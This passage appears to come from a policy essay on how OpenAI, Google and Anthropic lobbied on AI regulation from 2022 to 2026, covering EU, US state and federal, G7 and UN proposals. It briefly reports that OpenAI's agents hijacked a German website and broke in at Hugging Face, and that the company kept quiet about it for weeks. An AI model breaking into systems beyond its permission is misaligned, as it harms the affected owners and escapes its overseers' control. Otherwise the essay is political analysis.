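In September 2022 OpenAI sent European officials a seven-page white paper on the draft AI Act. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) described the white paper after TIME obtained documents through freedom of information requests. The draft act placed its strictest duties, such as traceability and human oversight, on "high risk" systems. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT, was not high risk in itself, although customers could put it to risky uses. Microsoft and Google had similarly argued that these duties should fall on the companies that put a general model to a risky use, rather than on those that built it.

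OpenAI also asked officials to drop an amendment that would have classed a system as high risk if its text or images could pass for human work. It wanted to update systems for safety reasons without waiting for a new assessment, and it wanted minor uses in employment and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions, to be exempt. It got much of what it asked for. The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and gave "foundation models" a shorter list of duties.

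Some of these requests were reasonable. An exam question that a teacher checks poses little danger, and a slow approval process could delay a safety fix. The paper also came eight months before OpenAI's founders proposed their international authority, so its omission of the authority is unsurprising. The founders themselves wanted light rules for existing systems.

OpenAI was less forthcoming about which rules it would accept. A European Commission source told Perrigo that at a meeting in June 2022 the company's staff "did not tell us what good regulation should look like". Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, read the white paper as a request to let OpenAI regulate itself. In May 2023, the month of the founders' post, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the law, but he soon withdrew the threat. OpenAI later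 signed the code of practice that accompanies the Act and says it was the first US company to do so.

### California's SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill much closer to the national stage of the founders' plan. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety and security protocols against critical harms, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. The state's attorney general would have enforced it, and a new Board of Frontier Models would have shared in oversight. OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to its author, State Senator Scott Wiener.

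Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued that these risks were a national security matter and that federal agencies had the expertise to handle them. He said that if states competed with Washington for the few people who understood the subject, both would do the job worse. He also warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). His reply was mostly fair, because although Kwon objected to state officials enforcing the rules, he hardly discussed what they would require of OpenAI.

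Kwon had a respectable case for federal law, and OpenAI's founders had written about countries, not American states. But the federal measures he praised were much weaker than SB 1047. OpenAI had endorsed three bills in Congress, which would have given the new US AI Safety Institute legal backing, widened researchers' access to computing, and paid for AI education. As he described them, none would have required a developer to make a model safe before releasing it.

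Kwon did not ask for an international body in the letter. He cited international cooperation as another reason for California to hold back, since the Biden administration had already signed the Bletchley Declaration and two similar agreements. Those agreements were not binding, which made them an odd argument against a binding law from a company that had wanted inspectors with power over its products.

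Google also objected to the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though the company was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

### The Trump administration's AI Action Plan

In early 2025 the new Trump administration, which had already rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, asked for advice on a national AI Action Plan. In March, OpenAI sent a submission by its head of global affairs (Lehane, 2025), Google sent its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), and Anthropic sent a paper (Anthropic, 2025).

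| Subject | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing frontier models | A "purely voluntary" partnership with government | Standards and protocols for national security risks, written with industry | Keep the AI Safety Institute; require tests if evidence shows critical risks |
| State laws | Preempt rules on frontier model security for companies that join the partnership | Preempt laws affecting frontier models | No request |
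| Chip exports | Fewer limits for friendly countries, strict ones for China | "Balanced" controls that do not handicap US cloud companies | Tighter controls and more money to enforce them |
| Other countries | A "Compact for AI" among allies | Shared technical standards; action against restrictive foreign rules | Agreements with individual countries to prevent chip smuggling |

The first item in OpenAI's submission was preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. Lehane counted 781 AI bills in the states that year and cited SB 1047 as the kind of law he meant. In return for working with the government, companies would get classified information about threats, an easier route to government contracts, and protection from liability. The same exchange appears in an interview with Lehane in Insurance Journal (2025).

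Seven months after telling California that regulation should be left to the federal government, OpenAI asked the federal government for a voluntary scheme. It had returned to the first stage of the founders' plan and wanted the federal government to stop the states from moving to the second.

Of the proposals in the three papers, the Compact for AI came closest to an international institution. Its members would have had easier access to capital and supply chains for building data centres, and would have agreed on some common standards for protecting those centres. Lehane hoped it would grow into a worldwide network of American allies that competed with China's. The compact's purpose was to build more data centres, and it assigned nobody to check which models were trained in them. An agreement on guarding data centres might still be a useful start for a safety agreement, since inspectors would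 need to know where the centres were.

OpenAI described the market for American AI as the whole world "less the PRC and its few allies", and wanted to bar those countries from using American AI. Altman had asked for Chinese help with safety rules less than two years earlier. The submission also asked for international action on trade. Lehane wanted the US to coordinate a global ban on Huawei chips and other infrastructure aligned with the Chinese Communist Party.

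Google gave more conventional advice, asking the US to promote standards through the International Organization for Standardization, where industry experts and national bodies agree on technical specifications. It repeated this in a public summary, along with its plan to write protocols for frontier risks with "aligned countries". Neither document listed a shared laboratory or an inspectorate among its main requests. Google complained that AI policy had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" a month before Hassabis, who works for the company, told TIME about his worries over international standards.

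Anthropic went further than the other two towards compulsory rules by describing how voluntary tests could become mandatory. It wrote that developers "should be required" to test their systems if evidence showed critical national security risks, and that the government first needed the ability to gather such evidence. It also reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its best model at the time, had become better at some parts of biological weapons development.

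Anthropic was stricter than OpenAI on exports. It wanted to ban sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the existing limits. It also proposed that countries with a high risk of smuggling sign an agreement with the US before hosting more than 50,000 American chips. They would have to align their export controls with America's and stop their companies working with the Chinese military. Such agreements would give the US some information about where chips went, which any later inspectorate would need. Anthropic wanted them so that America would remain "dominant over China". After the administration published its plan, Anthropic again asked for strict export controls in *Thoughts on America’s AI Action Plan*.

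The companies could fairly answer that the administration had asked how to keep America ahead and would have rejected a proposal for a global inspectorate, so it made sense to ask for things officials might grant. But Anthropic suggested possible mandatory testing to the same officials, so OpenAI and Google could have asked for more than they did.

### The Senate hearing of May 2025

Altman gave senators a similar message two months later. Ted Cruz, chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, opened the hearing by contrasting America's light regulation of the early internet with Europe's "command and control policies". He attacked the Biden administration for preparing the way for audits, risk assessments and certification, and accused many in the industry of foolishly supporting these measures, according to the committee's official record, *Winning the AI Race* (2025). In his opening statement,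 Altman agreed with Cruz about innovation and hoped AI would repeat what had happened with the internet. He spoke mostly about energy, chips and data centres.

Later in the hearing, a senator asked how harmful it would be for America to follow the EU and create "a heavy-handed prior approval" process. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman replied, according to a transcript by Coconote. The question was loaded, since few witnesses would defend a process described as heavy-handed. But licensing is a form of prior approval, and Altman had suggested it to the Senate in 2023.

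His written testimony, as quoted by Fortune, called for "an American-led version of AI". The day before the hearing, OpenAI had announced a programme to extend its Stargate data centre project to other countries.

### Political donations

Greg Brockman, who co-wrote the 2023 post, became one of the largest political donors in the AI industry. The political committee Leading the Future began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from Brockman, his wife, Anna, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and others. It supports candidates who favour a single national AI policy over state laws. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law on frontier AI safety. The Brockmans also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., which supports President Trump.

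These were personal gifts, so they do not establish what OpenAI wanted. The company's president does have some influence over its policy, and the committee opposed differing state laws, as OpenAI had in its 2025 submission. However, by the summer of 2026 OpenAI was praising the RAISE Act as a model for Congress.

Anthropic's best-known donation was the $20 million it gave in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. Because the money came from the company itself, it is better evidence of a corporate position than the Brockmans' gifts are. But the donation concerns the national stage of the founders' plan and does not show that Anthropic wanted an international agency.

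### OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026

At the start of June 2026 the White House issued an executive order on frontier AI, and officials began writing procedures to test the most capable models' hacking abilities. The same week, OpenAI published a plan for Congress, and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan were circulating a draft bill, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

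OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reversed much of what the company had asked for in 2025. It called for federal law to require:

- a government evaluation of the most capable models before release, by CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute
- a yearly audit by an independent firm
- reports of serious safety incidents
- protection for whistleblowers and for unreleased model weights

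In 2025 OpenAI had wanted liability protection for companies that volunteered, but the blueprint opposed "blanket safe harbors from responsibility". It also asked for regular assessments of how companies used powerful models internally and how far they had automated their own research. These assessments would have covered OpenAI's internal work well before a product launch, a stage that Hassabis's framework a month later did not cover.

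The blueprint still gave CAISI less power than the founders' authority would have had, because CAISI could evaluate a model and recommend changes but could not "approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model and would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could go ahead without penalty. The tests would become compulsory only once CAISI had enough expertise.

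The journalist Shakeel Hashim, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, pointed out that it was unclear what should happen if CAISI found a model too dangerous to release. Publicity might stop a company that cared about its reputation. A company that was losing the race, or that honestly disagreed with CAISI's testers, could release the model anyway, whereas the authority the founders had proposed could have restricted it.

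Internationally, the blueprint relied on the network of national AI safety institutes, which it said might over time develop methods for governments to "assess whether agreed safeguards are being implemented effectively". This was the first time OpenAI had raised verification in a document written for legislators. It did not ask Congress to arrange an agreement on the safeguards, which would have to come first.

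A day later, OpenAI (2026) published the policy agenda that mentioned international bodies. It listed them among several "more ambitious ideas" for the future, alongside incident reports and plans for containing dangerous models. The bodies would "facilitate coordination" on risks, safeguards and security incidents. OpenAI wanted officials to begin thinking about them but did not ask a government to create one. The detailed blueprint, which a congressional aide was far more likely to use, did not include the idea.

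### Improvised restrictions

In June the government restricted Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, without waiting for its own procedures. These were the interventions that had alarmed Hassabis. The administration still publicly opposed anything like a drug regulator for AI, but officials privately admitted they could no longer leave the industry alone, Axios reported. The limit on foreign access to Fable 5 led the British government to study what losing the best American models would cost its economy, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026).

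After the June restrictions, a compulsory test with a deadline looked more attractive to the companies than it had in 2025. *Keeping America out in front on AI*, an OpenAI newsletter from that summer, called for a review process that led to timely release and was not "an unpredictable bottleneck". OpenAI had been pressing the administration to give CAISI a central role. Under the company's blueprint, the government could not have held up GPT-5.6 once the deadline had passed. OpenAI had published the blueprint before the restrictions, but after them a company could support it either because it feared AI or because it feared more restrictions like June's.

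### Reverse federalism

OpenAI called its new strategy "reverse federalism". States would pass similar laws on frontier AI, and Congress would then turn them into a national law that would replace the state ones. The templates were New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315, and California's SB 53, which Wiener had written after the veto of SB 1047. SB 53 required developers to disclose their safety plans, and SB 315 added independent audits.

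OpenAI was also trying to limit what the states did. In July, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) warned them against "mission creep". Lehane thought states should leave major national security risks and highly technical reviews to federal experts with access to classified systems. Kwon had made the same point about SB 1047, but OpenAI now accepted some compulsory state rules while it waited for federal ones.

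Lehane described national legislation as critical to a US-led international framework. This restored the link the founders had made in 2023 between national and international rules, and added the states as a first step. He still did not ask Congress to instruct American diplomats to negotiate such a framework, or to set a date for it.

On 9 September Lehane went further and asked Congress to pass mandatory safety requirements before it adjourned. He also endorsed four California bills. SB 813 created a process for approving independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 set rules for AI auditors. The other two covered children's use of chatbots and the screening of synthetic DNA orders. He admitted, without saying which, that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of these bills and had reconsidered "in light of the recent jump in capabilities".

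The admission was unusually frank for a corporate policy post. But all four bills had already passed the legislature, and Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 the same day (Shah, 2026, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*). OpenAI's support came too late to help any of the bills through a difficult vote. It may have helped the two still awaiting Newsom's signature, but it could not have done much for the others.

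Lehane also wanted a law requiring companies to promptly notify anyone whose systems their models had broken into. According to Shah, OpenAI officials had learned weeks earlier that the company's agents had hijacked a German website in the spring, and had kept quiet about it. That silence would have broken such a law, but OpenAI could still sincerely support one, and perhaps it needs a clear rule.

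On 3 September, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, asked all the frontier laboratories to agree at once on a framework for pacing development that outsiders could verify. The five signatories, who included Wiener, believed that AI was moving faster than governments could act, but said the framework should not replace state, federal or international action. At the time, OpenAI was treating their state laws as the foundation for national policy.

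### Google and Anthropic in 2026

Google's change in position is harder to trace through official papers. In 2025 it asked for preemption and voluntary standards. By September 2026 it was working with OpenAI and Anthropic to set up the kind of standards body that Hassabis had proposed in July. Hassabis published his essay under his own name, but Google's work on the body suggests that its management did not oppose the idea. The proposed body was national, and Google did not formally ask any government for the CERN for AI that Hassabis had spoken of since 2023.

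Anthropic moved the least, because it had started closest to compulsory rules. It endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, before the final vote, while OpenAI was still asking California to align its rules with federal and European ones. By June 2026 Amodei wanted a federal agency that could, from its first day, block a dangerous model, as Axios noted when it compared the three executives' plans. OpenAI's rival Anthropic was thus asking for almost all of the national stage of the OpenAI founders' plan. Internationally, Amodei proposed only his coalition of democracies.

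### Capture, delay or a change of mind

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, accused Amodei in August 2026 of seeking "regulatory capture", in which regulation ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. He said Anthropic was using fear of AI to obtain rules that only it could easily follow. He predicted that models would wait in long queues for approval while China faced no such delays. Axios reported a similar worry about all three companies, because they already had the lawyers, security staff and government contacts that a complicated certification process would require.

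Amodei replied that Anthropic tried hard to design rules that would slow the frontier companies and help smaller ones. According to Kahn, he pointed out that many of the measures Anthropic had supported exempted companies with low revenue or small training budgets. OpenAI's blueprint was also meant for only the most capable models. Such exemptions work well for a start-up that builds products on other people's models, but much less well for one that is catching up with OpenAI, because it would reach the threshold at about the time it became a serious competitor. They also do little for a developer that wants to publish a frontier model's weights, which it cannot recall if an auditor later finds a problem.

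Kahn was unimpressed by Sacks's argument. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. Large chains probably do find those rules easier to follow, but he thought the public was better off with the rules. This seems right, and it means a rule can benefit both Anthropic and the public. Which of them benefits more depends on details such as who approves the auditors and what an audit costs.

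OpenAI's conduct in 2024 and 2025 looks more like an attempt to delay binding rules than an attempt at regulatory capture. It told California to wait for federal action, then asked the federal government to keep its approach voluntary. A company that wanted to use regulation against competitors would have welcomed SB 1047, which covered only very expensive models, or asked the Trump administration for a licensing agency. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and did not ask for a licensing agency.

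OpenAI explains its 2026 lobbying by saying that AI had become much more capable, and some facts support this. The blueprint came out seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, so the company was not simply repairing its reputation after that scandal. It also asked for measures that would burden it, including outside assessments of its internal research, and dropped its request for liability protection. By September it was reporting that its agents could do research tasks that would take a skilled person several days.

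Growing capability cannot explain the whole period, however. AI also improved between 2023 and 2025, when Altman went from suggesting licences to calling prior approval disastrous. Political changes fit the dates better. OpenAI asked for licensing when senators were eager to regulate, for voluntary partnership when a new president wanted to deregulate, and for compulsory tests in the same week the White House issued its order on frontier AI. Anthropic's requests changed much less under the same two presidents. The timing of OpenAI's requests suggests that its support for regulation could weaken again if Washington lost interest. The company could still be sincere in 2026, since people often discover good reasons for a policy once it becomes possible.

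OpenAI's lobbying on preemption may be a better test of whether it has changed its mind than anything it has published. In the blueprint, OpenAI said that Congress should displace state laws on frontier safety once a comprehensive federal framework was in place. If Congress offered to displace them in exchange for a weak federal law, a company that wanted delay would accept, while one that had changed its mind would have to lobby against a bill that gave it the single national rulebook it had been requesting since 2024.

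## What the executives asked of governments at summits and the UN, and what governments answered

Only governments can found an international agency. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in June 2023 that he would favour an AI agency modelled on the IAEA. A month later, Britain chaired the Security Council's first meeting on AI. China said AI should not become a "runaway horse", and the US warned against using it to censor or repress people, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*.

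In September 2024 the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* explains that the dialogue would draw on the panel's expertise and work towards an international framework for AI. The advisers did not recommend an agency, but they thought governments might need one, with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, if the risks became more serious and more concentrated.

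That order made sense while governments still disagreed about how real the danger was. But "more serious" is as vague as the "eventually" in OpenAI's 2023 post, so governments had no clear signal for when to move on from talks. Spain and Costa Rica led months of negotiations before the General Assembly approved the dialogue and the panel in August 2025.

### Four summits and no institution

Executives mostly called for an international AI institution in newspapers and interviews rather than at the AI summits. At Bletchley in 2023, governments agreed to a scientific report much like the work that Suleyman and Schmidt wanted a panel to do, but Hassabis's remarks about a CERN and an IAEA for AI had no visible effect.

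In Seoul in May 2024, companies made voluntary safety commitments, and several governments agreed to link their AI safety institutes in a network that OpenAI later wanted to build on. In Paris in February 2025, Hassabis called for international rules. China signed the summit's declaration, but the US and the UK refused to. In New Delhi in February 2026, Altman said the world might need something like an IAEA, which was the plainest request made at any of the four summits.

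None of these meetings created a standing body with power over AI developers. A company that wanted one would have needed a government to put it into the draft agreement well before the meeting began. There is little sign that any company looked for a government to do this.

### Lunch in Evian

The executives had a better opportunity on 17 June 2026, when they joined the G7 leaders for a working lunch in Evian at France's invitation. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, call the invitation unprecedented. Altman, Hassabis, Amodei, Alexandr Wang of Meta and Arthur Mensch of the French company Mistral attended. President Trump brought his secretaries of state, commerce and the Treasury. The leaders of Britain, Canada, France and Germany were also there, along with guests from outside the G7.

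Altman sat between Trump and President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi of Egypt and was the first chief executive to speak, an OpenAI official told Semafor. "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," he warned the leaders, according to Brookings. He suggested an international forum, perhaps led by the US, to set standards for advanced models. Hassabis, four weeks before he published his framework, asked for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would ideally cooperate closely with "the international democratic community". Amodei urged countries to "resist the temptation to splinter".

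Chris Lehane of OpenAI told reporters afterwards that there had been "really a coalescing" of countries and companies around the forum. But the agreement he described was only to look into the matter. Democratic countries would try to create a space in which they could "ultimately see if there's a way" to establish some standards. The only account of this agreement came from OpenAI, the company that had proposed it.

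The leaders adopted nine declarations, including one on protecting children online. Their other discussions of AI centred on supply chains, sharing information about incidents, and infrastructure. Tanner and colleagues do not list a standards forum among the results. The leaders' texts also did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's existing scheme for companies to report on their AI safety practices, although ministers had updated it in May.

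Lehane hoped the standards would help to secure "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models". This probably mattered a great deal to the Europeans and Canadians present, because the Trump administration had cut off foreign access to Anthropic's best models the week before. They had reason to want a forum even if they were not worried about superintelligence, so their interest in Evian is weak evidence of support for an agency that would restrain anyone.

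The OpenAI official said that Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, had compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board, which he chaired from 2011 to 2018. Suleyman and Bremmer had suggested the same model three years earlier. The board is not based on a treaty and cannot compel its members, who agree on standards and then put them into their own law. It is a realistic model for a body that governments could set up quickly, but banking regulators already had legal powers over banks when they joined, and most governments still have few such powers over AI laboratories.

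Brookings advised the G7 to accept the executives' offer on conditions, writing that a standard without enforcement is "only a suggestion". It argued that the executives mainly wanted to avoid the cost of meeting different rules in every country, and that purely technical standards would achieve this while letting governments appear to be acting. Brookings also wanted standards for the companies' behaviour, including audits and rules on competition.

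Its best precedent is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. The task force can blacklist a country that ignores its standards, which makes banks elsewhere wary of dealing with that country. This penalty requires neither a universal treaty nor inspectors with the right to enter buildings. For AI, the equivalent would be the G7 closing its markets to a developer that failed the tests. But most of the relevant developers are American, so the US would have to agree to let other governments penalise its companies.

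### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The UN held the first session of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance on 6 and 7 July, three weeks after the lunch. All 193 member states had a seat, alongside companies, academics and civil society. Guterres opened it by calling for a global system to govern AI. The US sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth.

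The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank "capacity-building" first, meaning help for countries that lack the skills and equipment to use AI. Most other groups put safety first. Governments' ranking matters for any proposed global agency because they would have to vote for it, and many of them want a share of the technology more than protection from it. An AI agency that offered only inspection, without technical help like the IAEA's, would probably attract few of the countries that spoke in Geneva.

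The companies were most prominent that week in a different body, the AI for Good Global Commission, which President Paul Kagame of Rwanda, Marc Benioff of Salesforce and the head of the UN's telecommunications agency had launched on 2 July. It has about 44 members, including heads of state and executives such as Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Brad Smith of Microsoft, James Manyika of Google and Jack Clark of Anthropic. A month before the launch, Clark had set out the conditions on which Anthropic might pause. The commission's priority, however, is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline.

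The companies had behaved similarly when the UN launched the dialogue in September 2025. Smith spoke about closing the gaps between countries and the role private investment could play. Meta's representative encouraged other countries to follow America's AI Action Plan. CSIS thinks the companies valued the dialogue partly for their reputations and partly for new business. Companies at the UN had mostly offered to build things, and the executives who talked about an IAEA elsewhere do not seem to have used the dialogue to ask for one.

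The session would have been an awkward place to make such a request. In a later discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, participants were broadly positive about the session but found the talks abstract. The General Assembly has authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

### Twenty governments propose an institution

A group of national leaders made the clearest official request for an international body. On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, Norway and Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asks companies for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification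 and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

Twenty-two people from 20 countries and the European Commission signed the call. They included the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and Spain, and the foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, which Altman had twice suggested could play a leading role. The call remains open to others.

Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, recruited some of them by text message. Carney replied within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in" (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026, *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*). Carney has also proposed a global "technology stability" body, which seems to develop the comparison he made in Evian.

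The proposed institution is weaker than the one OpenAI's founders described in 2023, because it could call a meeting when a model crossed a threshold but could not stop the model's release. It still includes thresholds and verification, the two elements that OpenAI's September proposal treated most loosely. *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* (Hallas, 2026) reported that the institution echoed a global body proposed by Anthropic. It does resemble what Amodei asked for in his essay of 12 September, which was common standards and coordination between governments, but he did not propose a new institution there.

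The signatories' main difficulty is that they control little of the technology. The UN's scientific panel found that the US has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. Neither signed, so all the signatories together can have at most about a tenth. They could found an institution without the US and China, but it would have few frontier developers to verify. The signatories' customers are worth more to the laboratories than their computers are, and a joint threat to close their markets would be harder to ignore, but the call doesn't include one.

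In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026), president of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, welcomed the calls for pacing but asked every country to act immediately, without waiting for an international agreement. Each country would license developers before they build and release their systems, halt recursive self-improvement and shut non-compliant companies out of its market. A small country that tried this alone would lose access to the best models and change little, so the idea works best for a group about the size of the one that had just signed.

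### The Security Council, 23 September

Two days later Altman and Amodei briefed the Security Council at a meeting France had called. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, also spoke. The Council was a fitting place to ask for an inspectorate, because the IAEA reports breaches to it.

Altman asked for international standards, "accurate and speedy" reports of incidents, and secure channels for governments and companies to share them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Stanciuc's *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (2026) reports that he also said no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable. Amodei asked governments to agree that AI must not build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing and for dealing with misuse and loss of control,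 according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), an Associated Press report.

Neither man is reported to have asked for an agency. Altman came closest when he said that countries which compete and "don't always like each other very much" had sometimes come together over a powerful new technology, and that this must be one of those times. BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) also quotes him as saying that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone. He had named the IAEA in February and July, but he asked these diplomats, who could have begun work on a similar agency, for standards and communication channels.

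Amodei's request for a way to verify what models can do was the more demanding of the two. Someone would have to do the verifying, and he left the Council to decide who.

Both men said their companies would slow down when safety required it. ABC News noted that both companies had released new models in the week or so since the men first called to "pace the frontier". This is a little less damning than it sounds, because Amodei's plan never required companies to stop releasing models, and a model released in September has usually been in preparation for months. Still, the diplomats had just heard that the moment called for "extreme care", and they could reasonably have expected some change in the release schedule.

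The governments answered differently. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said the executives were "telling us in stark terms" that governments could not leave it to them to prevent disaster, and he agreed. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age and called for international regulation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said worries about control were no reason to pause AI's development or "to constrain it with new global governance structure".

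### The American refusal

Kratsios was repeating a position he had taken a year earlier, at a Security Council debate in September 2025. "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI, he said then, according to Transformer's *The UN can take on AI without Trump*. He dismissed "so-called existential risk" as an ideological fixation. CSIS interpreted his remarks as scepticism about voluntary compacts as well as UN rules.

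This was a sharp change for the US. During Trump's first term, it had endorsed the OECD's principles for AI and helped to found the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments and experts. Under President Biden, it signed the Bletchley Declaration and sponsored a General Assembly resolution on AI. The second Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 said that international bodies promoted "burdensome regulations" and were increasingly open to Chinese influence. The plan's aim was for other countries to adopt American technology and standards.

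Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, wrote that one world government with centralised control of AI would mean tyranny. Few of the proposals go nearly that far. The objection, which Altman partly shared in New Delhi, is strong against a single global laboratory but much weaker against an inspectorate, which leaves the technology in many hands.

The administration evidently accepted, though, that states sometimes need a trusted way to check on one another. The day before Kratsios spoke in 2025, Trump told the General Assembly that the US would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He was proposing to use AI to check compliance with the convention, rather than to have AI itself inspected.

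In June 2026 the US also signed a statement with 34 other countries on what it called an AI Opportunity Partnership, and expanded Pax Silica, its initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals, to 24 signatories. Germany, the Netherlands, Kazakhstan and the EU joined Pax Silica that month. Their leaders signed the Norwegian and Finnish call in September, so they apparently saw no conflict between buying American technology and wanting someone to check it.

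On 22 September 2026, the day before Altman spoke, Trump told the General Assembly that the US "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI. He said the country was leading China "by a lot" and that he would not stifle the growth of a technology he called bigger than the Industrial Revolution. President Eisenhower did not seem to be giving up a lead when he proposed an atomic agency to the same assembly, because the Soviet Union already had the bomb and the US expected other countries to build reactors whatever it did.

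Støre told Zeff and colleagues that he heard the American president saying the only thing that mattered was beating China. Even so, Washington was quietly talking to Beijing. *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (Ruberry, 2026) described "tentative outreach" that included a possible hotline. A hotline would let one government tell the other that an attack on its networks came from a runaway AI agent, not an army. This would be useful after the summer's break-ins, and it needs no treaty organisation. However, a government would not learn through it about incidents the other side had missed or wanted to hide.

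### China's own organisation

China has been the more consistent supporter of international governance. It signed the declarations at Bletchley and Paris, and its Global AI Governance Action Plan, published three days after America's plan in 2025, made the UN the main forum. At the Security Council that September, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu said it was essential to keep AI under human control. He also condemned "artificially imposed technological barriers", meaning American limits on chip exports.

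CSIS explains China's support as an attempt to weaken American leadership and win friends in developing countries, which is surely part of it. A country that is behind in AI also has more to gain from rules that bind the leading country. But self-interest does not make China's support worthless, since the US also backed the IAEA for its own reasons.

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai, where it is to have its headquarters. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation. Nothing in that description suggests inspectors or limits on frontier development, so the organization resembles the half of the IAEA that shares technology. It fits the wish for capacity-building that governments expressed in Geneva, and it has moved from proposal to signed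 agreement faster than any of the executives' ideas.

In September 2026 China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that every country should be free to choose its own AI technology. He warned against "banding together into a petty us-vs.-them clique" and recommended open-source models. Open models would help poorer countries avoid dependence on American companies, but would also make it harder for any later inspectorate to do its work.

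### Whether US-led designs overcome the refusal

By 2026 Altman and Hassabis wanted the US to lead, and Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies. These designs arguably respond to the Trump administration's stated objections to Chinese influence, foreign bureaucrats and rules that clashed with American values. A body led by Washington, with only democracies as members, would remove most of those objections. The US would also lose less by joining a body it ran than by submitting to one it did not. Trump stayed through the lunch in Evian, and his Treasury secretary later helped develop a plan for a national testing body.

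The details look more like a retreat. Trump's executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. As Tanner and colleagues note, it expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Hassabis's framework began six weeks later with a voluntary review of up to 30 days. OpenAI's list of what its September standards would not be closely resembled the order's list of exclusions.

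These concessions had achieved little by the end of that week. Trump rejected global regulation the day after OpenAI published its standards, and Kratsios did the same a day later. OpenAI could reply that optional standards are not the "governance structure" Kratsios had in mind, and that its network of safety institutes might still go ahead. But the standards seem acceptable to Washington largely because no foreign government could use them to restrain an American company. The 2023 proposal was meant to make such restraint possible.

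American leadership also does nothing to win over China. Curi reported that OpenAI's proposal followed talks between the United States and China, so the company may have hoped to contribute to them. Two days later, Fu complained about cliques. The IAEA shows that a body with American origins can still work, but it gave the Soviet Union a seat on its board, and the executives have not said what seat China would get.

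The companies could not change the president's mind by asking for more, and they did push him at home, where OpenAI was requesting mandatory rules that same month. But they could have supported the governments abroad that already agreed with them. Shakeel Hashim argued in Transformer in 2025 that other countries could lay the groundwork for a later American administration to build on. The Norwegian and Finnish call fits that strategy. If OpenAI, Google or Anthropic had endorsed it at the Security Council, the company would have lost some goodwill in Washington, but it would also have given the strongest evidence yet that it wanted an institution it did not lead.

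### Britain's plan for the G20

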